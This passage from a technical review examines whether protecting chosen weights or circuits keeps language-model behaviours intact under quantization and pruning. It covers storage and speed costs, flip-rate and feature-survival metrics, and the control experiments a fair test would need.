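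*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which at least makes methods comparable by fixing the models, the tasks and the altered inputs. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes or a ranking of components. The benchmark then measures faithfulness at every size, rather than at a single cut-off, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Measuring many sizes suits compression, where the memory budget usually determines how much one can protect.

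Gradient-based attribution and methods that train a mask, as Edge Pruning does, gave the best results on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition built on the benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. Both ideas would be easy to try when choosing a protected set.

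### Training a model to have compact circuits

Training can change how concentrated a behaviour is in a few weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many places.

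The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average output. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting them severely impaired the model's performance on the tasks.

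The circuit for quotation marks relies on two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark, the other registers which kind it is, and the head carries that information to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Protecting so few parts would take very little memory, and a person could check each connection by hand.

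Other circuits are less self-contained. The one that tracks how deeply a list is nested uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the model, so protecting it still raises the question of which other parts it depends on. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

Single weights may also be easier to understand in these models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of the OpenAI models and found that a substantial share of its nonzero weights had an identifiable role, but did not find this in ordinary models. Knowing a weight's role would make it easier to judge whether it belongs in a protected set than knowing its saliency score would.

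Weight-sparse models need too much computation to be useful for compression. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, though better software could narrow the gap. They don't expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable models, and found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

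They also paired a sparse model with an existing ordinary one and trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a paired model on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving refusal. This could help locate a behaviour in a model that people use. But the bridge between the two models translates activations, so deciding which of the ordinary model's weights to protect would still require a separate search.

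## What does protection cost in memory, speed and compression elsewhere?

The more widely a behaviour is spread, the more weights a protected set has to include, and large sets take a lot of resources. Storage is the easiest of these to calculate.

### Storage for scattered weights

As in TaCQ, a scattered protected weight takes about 32 bits, 16 for its value and 16 to record its position. If r is the protected share and every other weight has N bits, then

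average bits = N(1 − r) + 32r

With a two-bit remainder and TaCQ's usual 0.35% of the weights protected, the average is 2.105 bits per weight. With a four-bit remainder, the average reaches 16 bits when the protected fraction r is 12/28, or about 43%, and protecting more than that makes the compressed model larger than the original.

When many weights are protected, the file can store a mask instead of a list of positions. The mask uses one bit per weight to mark whether that weight is protected, so it always adds one bit to the average. A list adds 16r bits, where r is the protected share, so the mask is smaller once r exceeds 1/16, or 6.25%.

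| Share protected | 2-bit remainder, positions listed | 4-bit remainder, positions listed | 4-bit remainder, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| 40% | 14.0 | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| 60% | 20.0 | 20.8 | 12.2 |

Critical Weight Protection (last row) keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits. The average is 11.2 bits per weight, or 12.2 with the mask that marks which weights are protected. Listing the positions of the protected weights instead of using a mask would make the model 30% larger than the original. Protecting only 20% of the weights would reduce the average to 6.4 bits, or 7.4 with the mask.

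Protecting whole layers requires almost no record of which weights are protected, but it uses extra bits for every weight in those layers. In Task-Aware Quantization, LeVi and colleagues store a quarter of the layers at eight bits per weight and the rest at four, for an average of 5.0. On Qwen2.5-7B, this adds 0.76 GB to a 5.19 GB model.

Averages like these can make a model sound smaller than it is. Five bits is 31% of 16, but the Qwen model takes up 5.95 GB, or 42% of its original 14.18 GB. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits, which stay at 16 bits and take up 2.03 GB.

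### What else could the same storage buy?

A protected model is larger than the same model without protection, so it should perform better. The useful comparison is between protection and other ways of using the extra bits.

The obvious alternative to TaCQ is to store every weight with one more bit. We can compare the two using Xiao and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all of which use the task's own examples as calibration data. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

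| | Average bits | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 2.10 | 36.1 | 49.2 |
| Unprotected GPTQ | 3.00 | 52.0 | 56.3 |
| Protected | 3.12 | 67.1 | 63.3 |
| Unprotected GPTQ | 4.00 | 65.0 | 63.0 |

At about three bits, the protected model matches the unprotected four-bit one and is nearly a gigabyte smaller. At two bits, protection recovers a lot of accuracy, but a plain three-bit model calibrated on the task is a better choice if there is enough memory for it.

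The comparison is less complete for small differences in storage. GPTQ here uses one grid for each row of a matrix. Giving every 128 weights their own grid would add an average of 0.125 bits per weight, about as much as TaCQ's protected set does, and would also reduce rounding error. The main results don't include GPTQ with these smaller groups, but they do include SliM-LLM, which uses groups of 128. TaCQ clearly beats SliM-LLM at two bits, so smaller groups alone probably wouldn't be enough for GPTQ to match TaCQ there.

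Storing some weights separately is not always the best use of a bit budget. In *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on Qwen3-8B at the same average number of bits. SSQR, a variant of SpQR, stores 1% to 5% of the weights separately. HPTQ puts all weights on a single evenly spaced grid and uses a Huffman code, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Unusually large weights therefore take more bits but don't need a separate list. HPTQ had the lowest perplexity. But SSQR separates whichever weights fall outside its grid, so the comparison doesn't show how HPTQ would perform against a method that separates weights chosen for a task.

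Al Hakim and colleagues test Critical Weight Protection at equal storage only when they compare ways of choosing which weights to protect, such as SNIP. Their main comparison is with four-bit AWQ, but the protected model uses nearly three times as many bits per weight, even before counting the mask. They also report results for FP8 and LLM.int8(), which store weights at about eight bits. Across three models and six safety measures, these two methods scored within 2.5 points of the original model in 35 of 36 comparisons, and 3.6 points away in the other. If the aim is to preserve the original model's behavior, storing all the weights at eight bits takes less memory and is simpler than protecting 60% of them.

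The version with 20% protected does fit under eight bits, but its results on Llama were mixed. Its accuracy on SafetyBench was 73.8%, compared with 75.6% for FP8 and 76.0% for LLM.int8(). Its rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer was lower, at 4.8%, compared with 6.5% for FP8 and 5.6% for LLM.int8().

A fair test would give each method the same calibration data and the same limit on total file size, including the positions of protected weights and the quantization grids. At 12.2 bits per weight, the test should include a uniform eight-bit model, which would be over four bits per weight below the limit. It should also include a model with a random 60% of its weights at 16 bits, since otherwise a benefit of the extra precision could be mistaken for a benefit of the ranking. Finally, it should include a smaller protected set, in case most of the 60% doesn't need protection.

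LeVi and colleagues come closest to this, with a control that gives the same number of extra bits to the last quarter of the layers. They also varied the number of layers at eight bits. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 33.3% with three layers protected, 34.6% with seven and 32.5% with 14. On the code test it fell slightly, from 48.0% to 47.2% and then 46.9%. The standard error is about one point, so these differences are mostly noise, and the extra storage for the larger sets seems to have improved accuracy very little.

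### Harsher compression for the remainder

If the model's size is fixed, the remainder has to make up for whatever protection uses.

In pruning, suppose the target is to remove a share s of all weights, and a share p is exempt. The removals must then come from the other 1 − p, so

sparsity of the remainder = s / (1 − p)

If pruning must remove half of a model's weights and 20% are protected, it has to remove 62.5% of the unprotected weights. That share rises to 83% when 40% of the weights are protected, and to 100% when half are.

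These figures can exaggerate the damage, because pruning might have kept many of the protected weights anyway. Suppose 500 of 1,000 weights must be removed and 200 are protected. If the protected set is unrelated to the pruning score, pruning would have removed about 100 of the protected weights and must now remove about 100 others instead. If the pruning method already ranked all 200 near the top, it removes the same 500 weights with or without protection, so protection does no damage but also has no benefit.

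The same trade-off applies to quantization. If the whole model may average B bits, the remainder gets

N = (B − 32r) / (1 − r)

bits per weight. On a budget of four bits, protecting 1% leaves 3.7 bits for the others, and protecting 5% leaves 2.5. At 10%, less than one bit remains. This matters to the protected circuit as well as to other behaviours, because the circuit reads what the remainder writes. Past some point, a larger protected set could do more harm through its inputs than it prevents in its own weights.

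### Protecting many behaviours at once

A model in general use has more than one behaviour worth keeping. If each of k behaviours needs a share r of the weights, and the sets are independent, together they cover

1 − (1 − r)^k

of the model. Fifty behaviours that need 1% each cover 39.5%. (It isn't 50%, because some weights fall into several sets by chance.) With a four-bit remainder, this brings the average to 9.7 bits with a mask, more than an eight-bit model. To prune half the model with that much protected, one would have to remove 83% of the rest.

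Ten independent TaCQ sets, each 0.35% of the weights, would together cover 3.4% of the weights and raise a two-bit model to an average of 3.03 bits, about the same as storing every weight at three bits. Which of the two is better may depend on the calibration data. The plain three-bit model scored higher than the protected two-bit model on both GSM8K and MMLU when its calibration data came from the task. When calibrated on general web text, it scored only 17.5% on GSM8K and 45.7% on MMLU, below the protected model, which was calibrated on examples from the task. Xiao and colleagues didn't prepare either kind of model for ten tasks at once.

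The sets of weights protected for different behaviours probably overlap more than independent sets would. If half of each 1% set consisted of the same weights every time, and the other halves were independent, fifty behaviours would cover about 23% of the model instead of 39.5%. In Task-Aware Quantization, most layers got the same number of bits whichever task supplied the prompts, so protecting several tasks that way takes little more memory than protecting one. It is unclear how much sets of individual weights overlap across many tasks. The more they overlap, the less reason there is to choose a separate set for each task.

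Another option is to keep one compressed model and a separate list of protected weights for each task, loading only the list in use. Fifty lists, each covering 0.35% of the weights, would take 5.6 bits per weight on disk, but the loaded list would add only 0.11 bits per weight in memory. But TaCQ also calibrates the remainder on the task, and removing a weight from a row can change that row's grid. A shared remainder would lose both advantages, and a model that gets a mixture of requests would need a way to pick the right list.

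### Speed

When a model generates text for one user, fetching the weights from memory takes far longer than computing with them. Nvidia's RTX 5090 can perform 209.5 trillion operations a second but read only 1,792 gigabytes in that time (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *FlashQuant*), so it needs more than 100 operations per byte to stay fully occupied. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is only one operation per byte. Smaller weights speed up generation because there are fewer bytes to read.

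Scattered protected weights can slow a compressed model disproportionately, even when they are a tiny share of its weights. The model has to multiply its input by the low-precision matrix, multiply it again by a mostly empty matrix of protected weights, and add the results. The processor's fast matrix units need regular blocks of numbers, so the scattered weights go to slower general-purpose units. Existing software also typically runs the two multiplications as separate kernels (programs on the graphics processor), so each kernel has to read the same input and write its own partial result.

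FlashQuant combines the two. It cuts both matrices into matching tiles, loads the input for each tile once, and does both multiplications before writing anything back. On three consumer graphics cards, with four-bit weights, this ran up to 1.53 times as fast as the best pair of separate kernels and 2.74 to 4.18 times as fast as 16-bit multiplication. These timings are for typical matrix operations from language models. A whole model would gain less because it also does other work.

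*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* reports that Qwen3-8B with SSQR generated text for one user about twice as fast as the 16-bit version on an RTX A6000. The speedup was roughly the same with up to 5% of the weights held out and the rest stored at two, three or four bits. Going from four bits to two evidently saved much more memory than time.

*QuantDemoire* (2025) reports a similar figure for a model that removes interference patterns from photographs. The method keeps 1% of the model's convolution weights at 16 bits, or one or two per output channel in a typical layer, and a specialised kernel processes them one after another. The compressed model ran 2.3 times as fast as the 16-bit one, and the protected weights added 6% to GPU memory use.

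Protecting scattered weights doesn't have to cancel the speed gained from compression if there is a good kernel for it. Xiao and colleagues suggest running TaCQ models with SpQR's kernel, and note that mixed precision can be slightly slower than uniform precision.

Protecting whole layers avoids the second multiplication because each layer can use an ordinary four-bit or eight-bit kernel. LeVi and colleagues timed several versions of Qwen2.5-7B on an Nvidia A40 with one user. TAQ-IS and TAQ-KL keep a quarter of the layers at eight bits, and TAQ-O keeps its chosen layers at 16 bits.

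| Version | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16 bits | 36.3 |
| TAQ-IS | 26.8 |
| TAQ-KL | 30.5 |
| TAQ-O | 35.9 |
| 4 bits throughout | 34.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 62.5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 227.3 |

TAQ-IS generated 35% more tokens per second than the uncompressed model, though the gain shrank to 11.6% with eight requests at a time. The other speed differences probably reflect the software more than the number of bits. TAQ-IS and TAQ-KL have the same size and the same number of eight-bit layers, yet TAQ-KL took 14% longer per token. Storing everything at four bits was slower than storing some layers at eight, and GPTQ took six times as long as the uncompressed model.

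Precision can also be chosen for tiles, which are blocks of weights larger than a single weight but smaller than a layer. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) lets each tile of a matrix use one of two four-bit formats. Both formats take the same space, which isolates the slowdown caused by switching between them. This slowdown was greatest when tiles were small and the model processed many tokens at once. For prompts of at least 128 tokens, matrix multiplication took 7.3% longer with tiles of 8 by 64 weights, but only 1.4% longer with tiles of 256 by 64. With 16 tokens, the extra time was under 1% for either size.

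Coarser units are easier for hardware to handle, but they protect more weights than necessary. If 0.35% of the weights were scattered evenly over rows of 4,096, each row would contain about 14 of them, so protecting every row that held one would protect the whole matrix. Important weights sometimes cluster in parts of rows or in particular heads, which makes the coarse approach less wasteful.

Pruning raises the same problem. Removing whole heads or channels leaves smaller matrices, which any hardware can use. When single weights are removed, some processors can skip the resulting zeros only if they follow a regular pattern, such as two in every group of four. If 20% of the weights are protected at random, about 2.7% of those groups contain three or four protected weights, so the pattern would remove some protected weights. Looser patterns leave more room for protected weights but save less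 time. In *SlideSparse* (2026), removing two weights in four made large matrix multiplications up to 2.0 times as fast, while removing two in eight made them about 1.35 times as fast. On small inputs, even the two-in-four pattern could be slower than no pruning, running at 0.8 times the original speed with a one-billion-weight Llama model on an RTX 4090 and a batch of 64.

### The cost of choosing

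For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues needed 2.76 hours to collect TaCQ's gradients and another 0.58 hours to quantize the model. GPU memory use peaked at 93 GB while collecting the gradients, which required at least two of their 48 GB cards. The uncompressed model takes up about 14 GB. Someone who compresses a model because they have a small graphics card would need access to a much larger machine to decide what to protect.

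Time and memory use grew more slowly than model size. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 4.37 hours for gradients, 2.56 hours for quantization and 139 GB of memory, on newer GPUs and with 16-bit instead of 32-bit gradients. Xiao and colleagues say that recomputing intermediate values rather than storing them would reduce memory use further.

Computing gradients from fewer examples would also save time. At three bits, TaCQ scored 63.2% on MMLU with gradients from 48 questions and 63.3% with gradients from 360. If the time scales with the amount of text, the smaller set would take about 20 minutes instead of 2.76 hours on the 7B model.

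Other ways of allocating bits can take longer. SliM-LLM took about two hours to quantize Llama-3-8B-Instruct in groups of 512 weights, over nine hours in groups of 256, and more than four days in groups of 64. Task-Aware Quantization took three to six GPU-hours for models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including the evaluation on 2,048 questions. It did about as well with 64 calibration prompts as with 512.

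All of these take far less compute than finding a circuit by testing its connections. Computing separate gradients for fifty tasks on a 7B model would take about 140 hours at TaCQ's speed. Edge Pruning needed roughly 1,120 GPU-hours for each search on CodeLlama-13B, so finding fifty circuits at that rate would take about 56,000 GPU-hours.

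## How can one tell whether the protected behaviour survived?

Compression papers usually report perplexity on general text and accuracy on standard tests. Both are averages, so they can stay the same while the protected behaviour changes.

Perplexity depends on the average log probability a model gives to the correct tokens of a text, so it can stay the same when the model gets worse at predicting one token and better at another. Suppose a model gives two correct tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and so has a perplexity of 2. If a compressed copy gives them 0.25 and 1.0, its perplexity is still 2, even though the first token's probability has halved.

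Rare behaviours also barely affect perplexity. If a behaviour decides one token in 10,000 and the probability of that token falls from 0.9 to 0.001, perplexity rises by less than 0.1%. Perplexity can even rank models in the wrong order. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's comparison, the GPT-2 with the inverted name circuit had a lower, and so better, perplexity (74.6) than one that had lost random heads (140.1).

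### Counting changed answers

A more direct approach is to compare each answer with the original model's answer to the same question. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use the term "flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong or a wrong one that becomes right. They tried six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ at eight bits kept flips negligible.

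Many wrong answers become right, even though a four-option question has only one right option, because models are less confident in their wrong answers and compression changes those more easily. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B-chat's top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One four-bit quantizer therefore changed 5.0% of the model's right answers but 13.2% of its wrong ones.

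At these rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right would change 30 right answers to wrong ones and change 53 of its wrong answers. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 right answers. Accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points, even though 83 answers have changed.

The definition of a flip leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the count on MMLU by 43%. These changes can matter a lot for refusal, because a harmful answer and an incoherent one both count as failures to refuse, but the harmful one is more dangerous.

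A flip doesn't always mean damage. Q-resafe retrains a compressed model and makes it more helpful than the original, so it would produce many flips. A test of protection needs to measure both flips, which show whether the compressed model still behaves like the original, and accuracy, which shows how well it does the task.

For free text, one can compare next-token choices instead. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, did this for 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The original and the copy read the same text, and at each position Felicio checked whether they ranked the same token first. This rate of changed choices closely matched a simple measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities:

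total variation = ½ × sum over tokens of |p − q|

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the copy's. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the copy gives them 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the total variation is ½ × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15. Averaged over a text, the share of changed choices was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and for 95% of the copies it was between 0.89 and 1.29 times. So a total variation of 0.05 means that roughly one choice in 20 has changed.

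KL divergence, which papers report more often, is harder to interpret. For a given model and kind of text, the rate of changed choices grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models that had different original models and test texts, and whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. Ranking by KL divergence gave the wrong order in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. So a lower KL divergence in one paper than in another is weak evidence of better compression.

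Total variation was less reliable on code, where the ratio fell below one for two newly tested models. Because both models read the same text throughout, the measure doesn't show how one changed token affects the rest of an answer. It also averages over all positions, but for a protected behaviour it makes more sense to measure at the positions that decide the outcome, such as the name in indirect object identification (IOI) or the first words of a refusal.

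### Checking features inside the model

A compressed model might compute the same answers in a different way, which the answers alone can't reveal. One way to examine its internal vectors is with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs them from a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The dictionary is fitted to the original model's vectors, so if compression shifts them, a feature may appear to fade even though the compressed model still represents the same thing in a different direction.

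Evan Duan used this method in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. Duan tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using an existing autoencoder for one layer of each. He rounded the weights to between eight and four bits, ran the original and rounded models on the same text, and passed that layer's activation vectors from both through the same unchanged autoencoder. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity in the two models across at least 200,000 tokens, and counted the feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

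| Bits | Pythia: change in perplexity (%) | Pythia: features surviving (%) | Gemma: change in perplexity (%) | Gemma: features surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0 | 98.3 | +2.6 | 99.1 |
| 7 | +2.3 | 86.3 | −5.6 | 81.3 |
| 6 | +14.7 | 62.4 | +4.0 | 51.3 |
| 5 | +71.2 | 38.0 | +17.7 | 27.7 |
| 4 | +371.1 | 14.5 | +46.1 | 12.4 |

At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity improves even though nearly a fifth of its features fall below the cut-off. On a second perplexity measure that gives the model more context, even the six-bit version is 3.5% better than the original, though only half its features survive.

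There is some reason to doubt the improvement. The unrounded Gemma has a perplexity of 458.5 by the first method and 46.4 by the second, while Llama-3-8B scores about 6 on similar text in other studies. Gemma may not have been working normally on this text, in which case rounding could have improved its score by accident. Duan reproduced the improvement on five samples of tokens, which rules out a lucky sample but not a malfunctioning model.

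The feature results look more reliable. Comparing the original Pythia with itself gave perfect correlations, so the procedure doesn't create changes of its own. But the share of features that count as surviving depends heavily on the correlation cut-off. For Pythia at six bits, it is 80% with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. Most of the features that didn't survive at six bits were degraded rather than lost, and none of Gemma's had a correlation below 0.5. Correlation also doesn't measure overall strength, so a feature that fired exactly half as strongly everywhere would count as intact.

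Pruning damaged mostly the same features as quantization. When Duan removed the smallest weights (about 16% to 18% of the total) to match the six-bit model's perplexity, the two methods' damage scores had a rank correlation of 0.98. Features that never fire strongly were the most vulnerable. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activity, 5% survived at six bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. This is a reason to start by checking protected behaviours that rely on weak features.

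Duan didn't test whether the model uses these features to produce its answers. The paper cites Borobia and colleagues' study of pruned models, which found that a feature's survival did not necessarily predict its causal importance.

For a protected circuit, though, a fixed autoencoder may be more informative than usual, because the circuit's weights are also unchanged and still respond to the original directions. If a feature has rotated away from the direction the autoencoder detects, the circuit may also miss it.

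### Circuits and features in compressed vision-language models

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated a circuit search after compressing parts of BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B, two models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a bridge module converts the vectors into a form a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. They compressed the encoder and bridge by either pruning half the weights with Wanda or rounding the weights to four bits.

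In one study, researchers used activation patching to find the circuits. They used 672 questions about the colour or size of objects, each with an original image and an altered one. They copied each component's activations from the original run into the altered run and measured how far the model's preference for the original answer returned. Then they compared the 25 most important and the 25 least important components before and after compression.

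| Model | Compression | Overlap, top 25 | Rank correlation, top 25 | Overlap, bottom 25 | Rank correlation, bottom 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | Pruned | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| BLIP-VQA | 4 bits | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA | Pruned | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA | 4 bits | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly keeps the circuit and quantization changes it more. Pruning did better preserve the components' order of importance, but quantization kept slightly more of the top 25, and the largest gap between the two methods is among the components that matter least. A small disturbance can easily reorder components that all have almost no effect, so the quantized circuits may have changed less than this gap suggests.

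To compare features, the researchers trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary shared by both models. Each feature has one decoder vector for the original model and another for the compressed model. The angle between the two vectors shows how far compression has rotated the feature, and a shorter vector for the compressed model means the feature is weaker there.

Pruned BLIP-VQA shared 98% of its features with the original, compared with 64% for the quantized version. But the shared features in the pruned model were nearly perpendicular to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.10, compared with 0.69 in the quantized model. LLaVA showed the same pattern less strongly, with 92% of features shared and a similarity of 0.47 after pruning, and 76% and 0.73 after quantization. So pruning kept most features but rotated and weakened them, while quantization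 replaced more features but kept the shared ones better aligned with the originals.

These crosscoders had to learn thousands of features from only about 470 images, and in the reported configurations between 24% and 86% of the features were never active. The main experiments also lack a crosscoder trained on two copies of the same model, which would show how much rotation appears when nothing has changed. Pruning also lowered performance more than quantization did. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, BLIP-VQA fell from 28.5% to 22.7% with pruning and to 26.7% with quantization. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the amount of damage rather than the kind.

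The refusal test used a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, and 420 harmful inputs, some with the harm in the text and others in the image. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it made sense.

| Version | Coherent refusals (%) | Incoherent replies (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 30% pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
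| 4 bits | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, pruning half the weights cut refusals from 39% to 22%. Harmful answers also fell, because many replies no longer made sense, so a test that counted only harmful answers would make the pruned model look safer than the original. Quantization also reduced refusals, though by much less. The paper's conference abstract therefore describes distinct kinds of damage from both methods, while the earlier abstract mentioned a sharp drop only for pruning.

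Elluru and colleagues also ran a random control. When they pruned half the weights in the 30 components that patching had ranked as most important for refusal, the model refused 32.5% of the time. Pruning 30 random components the same way gave an average refusal rate of 32.6% over ten trials. The bridge module had the highest patching score, yet pruning it alone left the refusal rate at 35.8%. On this evidence, protecting the top 30 components might have preserved refusal no better than protecting 30 random ones.

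### A test of protection

Suppose someone has protected a set of weights for writing database queries. The table lists the comparisons that would show whether the protection worked. Every compressed version should use the same quantizer and calibration data.

| Comparison or test | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The original model, run more than once | The difference is ordinary variation between runs |
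| The compressed model without protection, at equal storage | The extra bits would have helped wherever they went |
| A random protected set of equal size | Any weights kept at 16 bits would have helped |
| Prompts unlike the calibration data | Compression has fitted the model to one style of example |
| Off-target tasks | The gain came at the expense of other abilities |
| The circuit searched for again after compression | The right answers now come from a different mechanism |

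For example, the original model might answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of three compressed models with equal storage, the one without protection might answer 520, the one with a random protected set 550, and the one with the chosen set 640. Protecting the chosen set would then add 120 correct answers, 30 of which a random set would also have added. If the random set also reached 640, the search for important weights would have contributed nothing.

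One random set isn't enough, because results will vary between draws. It also helps to draw each set from the same matrices as the chosen one, with weights of similar size, so that protecting either set refines the grids of neighbouring weights by a similar amount.

Every version answers the same questions, so comparing them question by question makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the version that protects the chosen set correctly answers 60 questions that the version protecting the random set gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 30. The standard error of this 30-question lead is about √(60 + 30), or 9.5 questions, so the lead is more than three standard errors. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of about 20 questions, and the same lead could be mistaken for chance.

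The unprotected model needs a good quantizer, or protection will look more effective than it is. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studies a related method that protects the most sensitive directions in a model's activations. At equal average bits, protection improved perplexity about tenfold when the activations shared one scale, but made it worse at four bits and above when each token had its own scale. Even where perplexity improved, the gain did not carry over to tests of repeating patterns and retrieving information from earlier in the text.

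The test prompts should differ from the calibration data in more than their content. A query-writing test could use unfamiliar databases, longer questions and another language. If the protected behaviour is refusal, the off-target tasks must include harmless requests.

Searching for the circuit again in the compressed model is the hardest step to interpret, because several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and two searches may find different ones even in an unchanged model. Running the search twice on the original model, with different example prompts, shows how much difference to expect. If the compressed model's circuit differs from the original's by no more than that, the difference is not evidence of a new mechanism.

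A circuit that passes tests in the original model still needs testing after compression. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares ten ways of choosing which components to keep when pruning 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When a chosen circuit better reproduced the original model's behaviour under patching, the pruned model tended to do worse on a set of yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed. In a separate test of quantization at a fixed budget, the same patching score predicted neither better nor worse results.

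### Which studies ran these controls?

None of the protection studies discussed here ran the whole test. The table covers the main experiments of three of them, including *Reasoning-Aware Compression* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026), which protected the most vulnerable weight matrices in two reasoning models.

| Control | Xiao and colleagues (TaCQ) | Al Hakim and colleagues (Critical Weight Protection) | Twagirayezu and Mitra |
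|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, equal storage | Nearly | No | No |
| Random set, equal size | No | No | Yes, three draws |
| Prompts unlike the calibration data | Yes | Yes, including other languages | Partly, new problems from the same tests |
| Off-target tasks | Partly, other subjects in the same exam | Yes, ordinary requests in English | Partly, other reasoning tests |
| Circuit searched for again | No | No | No |

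The lack of a randomly chosen set of protected weights for comparison is a smaller problem for TaCQ than for Critical Weight Protection. Xiao and colleagues compared their ranking with others while protecting the same number of weights, and at two bits it clearly beat ranking by magnitude. Protecting a random 0.35% of the weights would probably do even worse, because few of them would be large or influential. TaCQ also used slightly less storage than its competitors, at 2.10 bits per weight against 2.125 to 2.15, except for plain GPTQ, which used 2.00.

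Al Hakim and colleagues protected 60% of the weights, and a random 60% would include most of the important ones. Neither their ranking nor SNIP's was clearly better, so the comparison doesn't show whether either beats random selection.

LeVi and colleagues controlled for storage with a single fixed set of layers, and Zhang and colleagues did not test another set of the same size.

Twagirayezu and Mitra designed the best set of controls for the choice of weights. They rounded each of the 196 to 224 matrices in a model to four bits, one at a time, and recorded how far accuracy fell. They then restored the most vulnerable matrices, between 10% and 40% of the total, to 16 bits, and compared this with restoring random sets or the least vulnerable matrices. They used separate problems for ranking and testing.

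Their rankings are noisy, however, because each score comes from 30 problems per test, so one answer changes it by 3.3 points. On MATH-500, only three of the 224 matrices in the Llama model showed any loss. On ProofWriter, a test of formal deduction, rounding one attention matrix in the Qwen model lowered accuracy on the ranking problems by 50 points, yet rounding every matrix raised accuracy on the test problems from 69.6% to 77.1%.

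That also makes their most striking result harder to interpret, a 12-point gain over the uncompressed Qwen model on ProofWriter with 10% of the matrices protected. Plain four-bit rounding accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the remaining 4.5 amount to about 11 of 240 problems. A score above the original's also can't be evidence that protection preserved anything.

Adding random sets to a study like TaCQ would take little extra work, because they need no gradients. At TaCQ's speed on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quantizing with five random sets would take about three hours, plus the time to test them.
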